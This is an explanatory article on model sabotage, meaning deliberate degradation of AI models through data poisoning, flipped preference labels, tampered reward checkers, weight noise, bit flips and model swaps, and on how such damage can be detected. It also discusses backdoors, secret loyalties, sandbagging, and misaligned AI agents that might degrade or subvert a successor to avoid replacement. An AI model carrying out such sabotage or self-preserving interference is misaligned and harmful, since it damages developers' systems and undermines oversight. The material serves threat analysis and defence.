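# Model sabotage: degrading an AI system's capabilities, and how it is detected

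## What is model sabotage, and who would do it?

Model sabotage is the act of deliberately making an artificial intelligence (AI) model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. The usual method is data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the data the model learns from. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes sabotage from model subversion, in which an attacker leaves the model's abilities intact but secretly gives it behaviour that serves the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne think sabotage is relatively easy to detect.

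### How developers build and run a model

The models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In pre-training, a program runs huge amounts of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable.

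Most of that text comes from the public internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data.

Post-training comes next and uses far less data, chosen with more care. Developers first train the model on examples of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the main model further to give answers that the second model scores highly. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to slip something into pre-training data, but post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider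 to tamper with it.

While training runs, engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and record its validation loss. This is the model's average prediction error on text kept out of training. For N tokens of such text the usual formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, the loss would be the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At one in five, it would be about 1.61. A lower loss is better, and in a healthy run it gradually falls.

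How well a model predicts text is only an indirect measure of its usefulness, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as programming problems with automatic tests. Once the model is released, users get its answers through a serving system, the hardware and software that run the weights. People outside the company see only this system's output, so a fault in it can look exactly like a worse model even when nobody has changed the weights.

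### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne list four things a saboteur might target in a deployed model. The first is intelligence, the general ability to reason, write code or solve problems. The second is agency, the ability to carry out long tasks with tools and little human help. A model could still answer exam questions well but lose track of its task halfway through a software project. The third is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing it. The fourth is computational efficiency, where the answers may stay as good as before but the owner pays more for each one.

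The list of four omits reliability, although a diagram in the same report includes damage to reliability as one of three kinds of sabotage, alongside damage to capability and efficiency. Reliability probably belongs on the list, since a model that completes a task one day and fails it the next is worse in a way that an average score can partly hide. Situational awareness is an odd target, because Banerjee and Aarne count it among the abilities a model would need to scheme on someone's behalf, so removing it might in some cases make a model safer.

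Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that plant bugs in a company's training infrastructure merely to slow its work down, because the target is not the model itself. They find such attacks quite plausible, though, in an arms race between the United States and China.

Subversion comes in three forms, which they rank by sophistication:

- **Systematic ideological bias.** The attacker poisons a model so that it leans towards a political line, such as that of the Chinese Communist Party, whenever the subject comes up. Evaluators can find this by asking about sensitive topics again and again, because the bias has no trigger to hide behind.
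- **Basic backdoors.** A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A coding model might write insecure code only when it meets signs that it is working on US government software.
- **Sophisticated secret loyalties.** The model works persistently for the attacker across many situations and needs no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne regard this as the most severe long-term threat, though in their judgement the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for it.

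*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses the term "secret loyalty" more broadly, for any model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. By that definition, simple secret loyalties already exist. According to the paper, researchers can train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), and audits of the models' behaviour alone do not detect them. The two accounts differ more over how much independent scheming the word "loyalty" implies than over the state of the technology.

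One of Banerjee and Aarne's examples is close to the line between sabotage and subversion. They imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage. The drone's owner loses capability, but Banerjee and Aarne reasonably classify this as a backdoor. Sabotage in their sense would make the drone worse overall, whereas this drone fails only where the attacker wants it to and passes its tests everywhere else.

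### Integrity or availability

Security engineers traditionally sort threats by whether they harm confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay uncorrupted) or availability (systems work when people need them). Banerjee and Aarne put both sabotage and subversion under integrity, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning have long put general degradation under availability. This difference can confuse people who read both literatures.

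The older usage goes back at least to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006). Their running example was a system that learns to tell normal network traffic from intrusions. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the system. An availability attack causes so many false alarms and misses that the system becomes effectively unusable and its administrator may switch it off. They called an attack "causative" if it worked by influencing the training data, so their closest category to poisoning a model into general incompetence is an indiscriminate causative availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues keep the same division for present-day systems. They describe availability poisoning as typically degrading a model on all inputs, and an integrity violation as making it produce what the attacker wants.

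The two vocabularies classify some attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which researchers fed a spam filter spam messages containing long runs of words that also occur in ordinary mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages. In NIST's terms this is an availability attack, because users can no longer rely on the filter to deliver their mail. Banerjee and Aarne would call it an integrity attack, because someone has corrupted what the filter learned. They reserve "availability" for cases like a flood of traffic that knocks a data centre offline. If the attacker had instead taught the filter only to let through mail from one fraudulent sender, it would be an integrity attack under both schemes, and Banerjee and Aarne would also call it subversion.

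So NIST classifies by the effect on users and IAPS by whether someone tampered with the system. The choice could affect how much attention sabotage gets. Banerjee and Aarne argue that availability needs little extra attention because companies lose revenue and customers during an outage, and so already work hard to prevent one. If sabotage is an availability problem, the same incentive should help prevent it, but probably less effectively, because a model that has become slightly worse at a few kinds of work is harder to notice than an outage. The definition by Barreno and colleagues, which refers to an unusable system, doesn't really fit such a mild case either.

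### Faults, sandbagging and the other meaning of sabotage

Models can also get worse by accident, through a bad batch of data, a bug in the serving system or a clumsy update. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude such design and implementation flaws from their guide to attacks. Sabotage is intentional, but a benchmark score does not show whether a drop was intended. Banerjee acknowledges in a shorter post on the same subject that a developer who sees a score fall may still struggle to find the cause.

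Sabotage also differs from sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. Both look like a low score from outside, but a sandbagging model still has the ability, so someone could bring it out, while successful sabotage removes or at least weakens it.

Much of the AI safety literature uses "sabotage" for something an AI system does to its owner's work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), for example, lists sabotage of a company's internal AI research among the harms that models used inside the company could cause. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares models with disloyal employees, and counts sabotage among the misaligned behaviours already observed in research settings. Model sabotage, by contrast, is damage that someone does to a model. The two meanings overlap in one case, when an AI system tampers with the training of another.

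### Four possible attackers

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker for integrity attacks as a whole. They do not list sabotage attackers separately, and most of their examples are of subversion, so the reader has to infer what each kind would gain from simply degrading a model.

**States** are the most likely attackers in their view. A state has money, teams that can sustain an operation against a well-defended target, and zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). It also has the clearest reason to prefer sabotage, since degrading a rival's models costs the rival time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence on this motive. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. Their theory covers sabotage of whole AI projects, not just single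 models.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object to the theory because AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence and its rules are much less clear. They also question whether any one state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that states cannot safely trust one another here. It argues, for example, that an American promise to use superintelligent AI peacefully would not reassure Russia. The dispute is about whether the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Even if it would not, a government that feared falling behind might still be tempted to carry out sabotage.

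States hold back mainly because the victim might identify them. An operation against American companies could damage diplomatic relations or lead to sanctions or retaliation. Zero-days are also scarce, and a state may not want to use one on a lower-priority target.

**Insiders** are employees with legitimate access. Some may be recruits of a foreign intelligence service, and so overlap with the first group, while others may act from ideology or a personal grievance. They know where monitoring is weak, and they can reach private post-training data that outsiders cannot. Banerjee and Aarne rate them moderately likely to attack. Prosecution is the chief deterrent, although it is unclear whether the law covers every case. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether the Computer Fraud and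 Abuse Act covers an authorised employee who subverts a model through ordinary access.

They worry most about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need. But that worry applies to subversion, not sabotage. A chief executive might want a model that is secretly loyal to him, but it is hard to see why he would want one that is worse than his competitors'. An aggrieved engineer or a foreign recruit is a more natural suspect for sabotage.

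**Misaligned AI agents** are systems whose training gave them goals their developers did not intend. AI companies already use models to write code and plan to automate AI research with them, so a misaligned model could have many chances to interfere with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne expect it to try to pass on its own goals, which again is subversion. It might also degrade its successor to avoid being replaced, though they do not discuss this. If it were caught, it would be retrained, modified or retired. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time probably could not carry out such an attack but might be able to in the near future, so their assessment may soon be out of date.

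**Terrorist groups** might hope to damage military systems or to bias a widely used model towards their cause. They have small budgets and limited skills, so they would have to rely on crude methods such as poisoning public datasets. Foreign groups risk military retaliation, and domestic groups risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne consider them moderately likely to try and less likely than a state to succeed.

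The list deliberately omits ordinary criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better and a thief cannot sell a degraded model. Banerjee and Aarne also exclude other financially motivated groups, which seems to include rival companies. That exclusion is less convincing for sabotage than for subversion, because a competitor does not need to sell the degraded model and gains whenever customers leave it.

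### Stuxnet, Operation Merlin and the present risk

Banerjee cites attacks on Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. Stuxnet, malicious software that many attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges by subtly changing how they ran while operators saw normal readings.

Merlin is close to data poisoning because the saboteur corrupts what the victim learns from, and the victim's own work then causes the damage. Stuxnet is more relevant to detection because the instruments showed nothing wrong while the centrifuges were failing. Performance monitoring can likewise miss a sabotaged model if the attacker has also compromised the monitoring.

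Two cases are very little evidence of how often this kind of sabotage happens. Banerjee says he knows of no other successful operations like these. He suspects survivorship bias, since victims dislike admitting that someone got in and attackers have no reason to advertise. He may well be right, but a reason why cases would stay hidden doesn't show that any exist. The two known cases show that governments will secretly sabotage a rival's technology when they fear it enough, but not that anyone could do the same to a large language model without being noticed.

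Banerjee and Aarne say in a footnote to their definition that sabotage attacks are unlikely at current levels of AI capability. States have historically reserved sabotage for military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems. They reasoned that AI was not yet important enough to be a target because the United States and China were not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and because AI systems were not yet instrumental in developing weapons. They expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons and comes to resemble critical infrastructure, so they recommend preparing early. However, their premise that there is no urgent race is a political judgment, and it could stop being true even if the models don't change.

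## How can a trained model be made worse?

An attacker can make a model worse by corrupting its training data or tampering with its trained weights. Most published research is about corrupting data.

### Choosing data to maximise error

Training looks for the weights that give the smallest error. Someone who poisons the data to cause general damage wants a large error, but has to get it through the developer's own training run. This makes general data poisoning a problem with two levels, one inside the other:

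choose P to maximise L(V, θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises L(C ∪ P, θ)

C is the clean training data, P is the poison (up to some maximum size), and C ∪ P is the two together. L(D, θ) is the average error on data D of a model with weights θ. The developer unknowingly solves the inner problem by training the model, which finds θ*(P), the weights with the lowest average error on C ∪ P. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing the P that gives those weights the highest average error on V, a set of clean examples kept out of training.

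Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how to craft a training example that makes a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, less accurate. Earlier researchers had poisoned only simple anomaly detectors. Biggio and colleagues gave a training example the wrong label and retrained the classifier. They then calculated which small change to the example would raise the error fastest, made that change, and repeated the process until the error stopped rising. They tested the method on classifiers trained on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they illustrate, one crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than an image with a randomly flipped label did.

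That is a large effect from about 1% of the data. But the attacker in this experiment knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. Each image in a set of 100 also has a large influence on the result.

The same method takes too much compute for a large language model, because every small improvement to the poison requires solving the inner problem again, which means another pre-training run. So researchers mostly skip the optimisation. They pick a kind of bad text, mix it into the training data at several rates and measure the effect.

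Many researchers who train models on bad data want to know how much cleaning web data needs, and are not studying attacks. Research on deliberate poisoning has mostly focused on attacks that leave a model's ordinary performance intact. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists "clean performance" among the standard measures of an attack. An attack does well on this measure if the poisoned model stays as good as the original on ordinary inputs, whereas a saboteur wants the model to get worse. The doses below therefore come mostly from crude, unoptimised junk, and a carefully designed poison might need less.

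### How much bad text pre-training can absorb

Language models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their training data. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was. Part of this rise came from training on a smaller amount of clean text in the same number of steps.

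Ru and colleagues argue that random tokens never look like real text, so a model can treat the two separately. Giving up accuracy on real text would barely improve the model's predictions of the noise, because noise is almost unpredictable. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that below a certain share of noise, the best model for the mixture is also the best model for the clean text.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another 124-million-weight GPT-2. As the share of incorrect data grew, the loss on the noisy training data rose a lot, while the loss on clean text rose only slightly.

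However, a model's loss and its usefulness can move in different directions. In one experiment by Ru and colleagues, noise tokens that came mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary hurt the loss less than fully random noise did. Yet a simple classifier that used the model's internal features averaged 69.8% on four text-classification tasks, against 71.1% with fully random noise. The gap vanished with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence of hidden damage.

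Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested much larger doses of junk. They took about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and added two kinds of junk: strings of made-up words, and extra web pages with the words in random order. The amount of shuffled text ranged up to eight times the amount of normal text. A model with 15 million weights got worse and stayed worse. A model with 330 million weights, trained for long enough, ended up better with the shuffled pages than without them at every dose except the largest, and Mohri and colleagues expected the same result at that dose with more training. Shuffled pages still carry some information, since a model can learn from them that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

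These experiments added junk to the clean text without replacing any of it. The larger models overcame the effect of the junk with more training, so an attacker who floods the web with this kind of text would mostly make training more expensive rather than make the model less capable.

Mohri and colleagues expect false text to harm a model more than meaningless text does. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen should learn that claim, and a larger model would too, because nothing marks the sentence as junk. They did not test this by training a model on false statements, but they did check how common such text is by asking an AI model to judge web pages that matched questions from a standard knowledge test. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it. An attacker targeting a single obscure fact would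 therefore have few accurate pages to outweigh. To lower a model's general ability, the attacker would have to do this on thousands of subjects at once.

### When noise wrecks a training run

The reassuring results on random noise depend on the kind of noise used. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion of Ru and colleagues because it rests on noise drawn from the whole vocabulary. Real noise, such as long strings of hexadecimal digits, uses only a few tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted noise made from five tokens, some runs diverged, which they defined as the loss staying more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps.

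Each setting ran with 20 random seeds, and none of the runs on clean data diverged. The choice of the five tokens made almost no difference. Divergence was more likely with more noise and in larger models, especially those with more layers. The most fragile model, with 35 layers and 2.5 billion weights, diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise.

The 15 per cent figure is very rough because it represents only three of 20 runs. The models also lacked a common stabilising technique called QK-layernorm, so a developer who uses it might see fewer failures. Making runs diverge would also be a poor way to sabotage a model secretly, because engineers would notice the problem in the training loss and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The attacker would waste some of the developer's time and computing power, but wouldn't get a bad model released. Ordinary filters should also catch text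 that is half made up of five repeated tokens.

### How damage grows with the dose

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds data quality to the usual formulas for predicting a model's loss. It offers a simple definition of quality as one minus the corrupted share of the data, so a dataset with 10% corrupted tokens has a quality of 90%. This definition treats all corruption alike, but the experiments above suggest that the kind of corruption matters at least as much as the amount.

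Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the whole curve. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training tokens was bad, and compared their perplexity on clean text. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is again better.) The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

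Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a matters a great deal to an attacker who can add only a little poison. Cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, but only to a tenth if a is 1.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2, meaning that the loss rises in proportion to the square of the share of poison, ε. Poison shifts the best weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. But Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and they proved that no smooth model of this kind can produce such an exponent in general.

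Their explanation starts from the fact that some of the useful information in the data sits in rare, extreme examples. Suppose that training limits the influence of any one example to some level τ. A low limit throws away information from rare clean examples, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). A high limit lets the poison in, which causes an error of about ε × τ^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data. The best compromise makes the two errors about equal, which happens at τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and each is then about ε^(β/(β+γ)). The loss grows with the square of the error, so

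a = 2β/(β+γ)

If β and γ are both 1, then a is 1 and the damage is proportional to the dose. Small doses can therefore do more harm than the valley argument implies.

Halder and colleagues prove this for a simplified statistical model. They offer it only as a plausible account of language models, because several of its assumptions haven't been tested on them. They also warn that the curve may change shape at very small doses, which are the ones an outsider could manage. In their training runs, both C and a grew with model size. A higher C increases the damage, but a higher a reduces it when the dose is small, so it is unclear whether larger models are damaged more at a given dose.

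### Junk at the end of training

All of these experiments mixed bad data into pre-training from the start. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, instead took four finished models and continued training them on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk posts in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts were over 100 tokens long and had no engagement. Under the second, another AI model sorted posts by quality, and junk meant clickbait, exaggerated claims and similar material. Each model then went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

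They varied the share of junk for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. The scores below are for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model answered after reasoning step by step, and RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text.

| Share of junk | ARC, popular junk | RULER, popular junk | ARC, low-quality junk | RULER, low-quality junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
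| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Without training on any of these posts, the model scored 77.2 on ARC and 93.9 on RULER. Training only on junk did serious damage under both definitions of junk. But at 20% junk the scores were close to the control, and with low-quality junk, mixing in 20% control posts restored them almost completely. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that training only on junk harms a model than that a little junk does.

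In most of its wrong answers on ARC, the model answered without thinking or dropped steps it had planned, perhaps because it had been trained on very short posts. Length accounts for much of the harm, but not all. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by length alone, the ARC score was 10 points lower with junk than with control posts, and when they selected by popularity alone, it was 16.6 points lower. It is unclear why popularity matters so much.

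Each training set held only about 1.2 million tokens, whereas large models are pre-trained on trillions. A tiny amount of data can apparently do a lot of harm if the model is trained on it last, with no other data mixed in.

### Why outsiders have a hard time

An outsider who publishes bad text can't control when a model is trained on it or what other text the model is trained on alongside it. Banerjee calls this tactic "spray and pray" because the text may not survive filtering, may not end up in the training set, and may not have the intended effect if it does.

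When Mohri and colleagues applied a standard set of filters to their sample of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, only 2.1% of it was left. The filters discard pages that aren't in English, are repetitive or lack common words such as "the" and "of". They then remove duplicates and keep the pages that a classifier rates as good. The filters would remove random characters almost at once, and an attacker couldn't just publish the same page a million times. To get through, poisoned text has to look like good writing, which makes it more expensive to produce in bulk.

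Filtering web text may stop helping as training runs grow. Mohri and colleagues found that sufficiently large models, trained for long enough, did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of the filtered versions they tried. They estimate that this would hold for an archive of 240 trillion tokens once a training run used about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest runs so far. Developers therefore have good reason to keep filtering for now.

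A large training set dilutes poisoned data. To supply 1% of a training set of 11 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 110 billion tokens, or about 110 million pages of a thousand tokens each, and all of them would have to get through the filters. Russia's Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that have published millions of articles designed for AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee has found no good evidence that they affected what models learned. Five million such articles would make up less than 0.05% of such a training set. A backdoor needs far less poisoned data, because clean data rarely contains the trigger and so doesn't counteract the poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough.

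Banerjee points out that post-training offers several chances to remove poison introduced during pre-training. The evidence on repair is mixed. Xing and colleagues tried to restore their damaged Llama model with 50,000 fine-tuning examples, which held 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. The best repaired versions were still 17.3 points below the original on ARC and 9 points below it on RULER. Fine-tuning had recovered more than half of the loss on RULER but hardly any of the loss on ARC. But they were repairing damage from the very end of training, with far less data than an AI company would have, so their result doesn't show that poison from early in pre-training would survive a full post-training process.

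### What an insider can do with less

An insider can avoid most of these obstacles. Banerjee and Aarne argue that someone with internal access can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They also think that companies probably check post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. They give no measurements to support this judgement.

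Post-training sets are also much smaller than pre-training sets, so each example has more influence. Altering 500 examples would change 1% of a 50,000-example post-training set, but only a negligible fraction of a pre-training set of trillions of tokens.

An insider could make a model worse by deleting training data, without adding any. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all research on poisoning involves inserting or replacing text, and that hardly anyone has studied attacks that delete it. Deletion seems well suited to sabotage because removing the best examples of a skill would make the model learn that skill less well and leave no bad examples for an auditor to find.

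Preference data, the human comparisons behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, offers another way in. The model that learns from them, usually called the reward model, gives each answer a score, r. The standard assumption is that the probability p of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If an attacker flips a random share η of the labels, the reward model sees a different probability:

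p′ = (1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p)

Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and an attacker flips a fifth of the labels. The data then shows a preference of only 74%, and the difference in score that the reward model should learn falls from about 2.2 to about 1.0. With unlimited data, the model would still learn to score A higher as long as the attacker flipped fewer than half of the labels. But real datasets are limited, and a weaker preference is harder to distinguish from noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) found that a 10-percentage-point increase in label noise could lower a model's win rate by 30 percentage points.

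Flipping labels at random is also crude. An insider who chose which labels to flip could reverse the preferences on one kind of task and leave the rest unchanged. That would be closer to the narrow poisoning that general benchmarks tend to miss.

For maths and programming, developers often replace human preferences with automatic checks. The model attempts a problem, a program tests the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. If someone tampered with the checker so that it failed good answers or passed bad ones, each affected problem would train the model to answer worse, even though every text in the training set would still be genuine.

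One way outsiders can interfere at this stage is through user ratings, which some companies train on. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a group of attackers could prompt a model to give bad answers and then rate them highly. They are concerned with ideological bias, but the same method could reward lazy or wrong answers. Honest users' ratings would still work against the attackers' ratings.

### Damaging the weights directly

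Someone with access to the stored weights doesn't need to bother with data. The simplest attack is to add a small random number to every weight. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the trained model sits near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the expected rise in loss is roughly

½ × σ² × (the sum of the curvatures of the loss, one for each weight)

Doubling the noise added to a model's weights roughly quadruples the damage. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a low-priority threat because noise raises the loss sharply, which the developer can detect by checking against its own records. This is true of heavy noise, but an attacker could add just enough to raise the loss slightly. Their argument therefore depends on how closely anyone compares the released weights with those records.

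Another method is to set weights to zero. Developers call this pruning and use it to make models cheaper to run, since a model can often lose many of its least important weights with little effect. Banerjee and Aarne say that the zeros leave an obvious trace, but this assumes that the attacker needs many of them. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that zeroing a single well-chosen weight among billions could destroy a model's ability to write text. The model's perplexity rose roughly a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Zeroing other unusually large weights did little harm.

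An attacker may be able to damage a model without editing a file, by flipping bits in its stored weights. Computers store each weight as a short row of bits, and some do far more damage than others when flipped. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 3 × 10^36. Many released models use 8-bit whole numbers, which limits the size of the jump, but they are vulnerable too. In *GenBFA*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) searched for the most damaging bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Flipping three of them cut its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 67.3% to zero.

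Attackers can sometimes flip bits in memory they don't have permission to write to. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this on an Nvidia graphics processor of the kind that runs AI models, and cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1% with a single flip. The attacker's program had to share the processor with the victim's, and error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, defeats the attack.

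Results like these show that a few changes can ruin a model, but a model that produces nonsense won't stay in use for long. Breaking a model with three bits is easy, but finding three bits that make it 5% worse at programming and change nothing else is probably much harder. A saboteur who wants the damage to last could instead make a larger number of milder changes, which is the more worrying possibility.

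Hardware can also cause errors without an attacker. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's largest model, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. Milder errors may have gone unnoticed. A corrupted weight looks the same whether a worn-out chip or an attacker changed it, so the weight alone can't prove sabotage. The pattern of errors might help, because random faults should usually hit unimportant bits, and three errors in the most damaging places would be very hard to explain by chance.

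### Replacing the whole model

An attacker could also train a poisoned version of the model separately and install it on the company's servers in place of the real one, without altering the real weights. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap, and it concerns them, though the other attacks on weights do not. Banerjee notes that it gets around every protection of the training data, since the attacker never touches that data. The attacker does need access to the systems that deploy the model. Regular checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed, should expose the replacement.

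Sabotage takes much less work than subversion, which requires the attacker to build a model that passes for the original while hiding something. A saboteur could substitute an earlier checkpoint of the same model, or a heavily compressed copy, which would write in a familiar style but be somewhat worse. The company may well have both in storage already, so an insider might not need to train anything.

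## Can an attacker reduce only agency, situational awareness or efficiency?

An old checkpoint or a heavily compressed copy is worse at nearly everything, so almost any benchmark could expose it. A more careful saboteur would try to lower one ability and leave the rest alone. The evidence that this works is strongest for efficiency, where researchers have poisoned models to use several times as many tokens while still giving mostly correct answers. The evidence for agency and situational awareness is indirect, and developers would also find it harder to notice a drop in either.

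### Agency and long tasks

The best-known measure of agency is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself needs. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve of this form:

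P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Long tasks magnify small losses of reliability. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is p^n, and the 50% horizon in steps is

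n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and its horizon is about 69 steps. At 98%, it completes the same task about 13% of the time, and its horizon is about 34 steps. Losing one percentage point of accuracy per step is hard to see on a test of short questions, but it halves the length of task the model can finish.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Gap in points |
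|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 9 |
| 69 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 |

The gap is widest at 69 steps, the undamaged model's horizon. Because 0.98 is almost exactly 0.99 squared, the damaged model's success rate is close to the square of the original's, and a number between zero and one differs most from its square when it is one half. To find this kind of sabotage, a developer should use tasks that the undamaged model completes about half the time.

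Such tasks are now scarce for the strongest models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a suite of tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR excludes any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when fitting its trend. If such a model's horizon fell from 60 hours to 30, it would still complete most of the tasks in the suite. On tasks that the original model completes 95% of the time, the damaged model would succeed about 90% of the time.

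The suite has other limits. All the tasks involve software engineering or research, which METR calls an important limitation, so an attacker might damage an agent's ability to do office work without changing its time horizon much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for AI overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A suitable older model may also have no current horizon estimate to compare with, because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before when it moved to a new set of tasks.

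### Are the steps really independent?

The compounding example assumes that they are, and this is its weak point. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines the closely related idea that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. In that case, a model's 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. The paper gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes later METR figures for the same model of about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 36%. The first pair suggests that failures become rarer as a task goes on, and the second suggests that they become more common.

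Toby Ord argued in February 2026 that the failure rate declines during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves can't show how this rate changes within a task, but repeated runs can. A developer who suspects sabotage should therefore run the same long tasks many times and record where each run fails.

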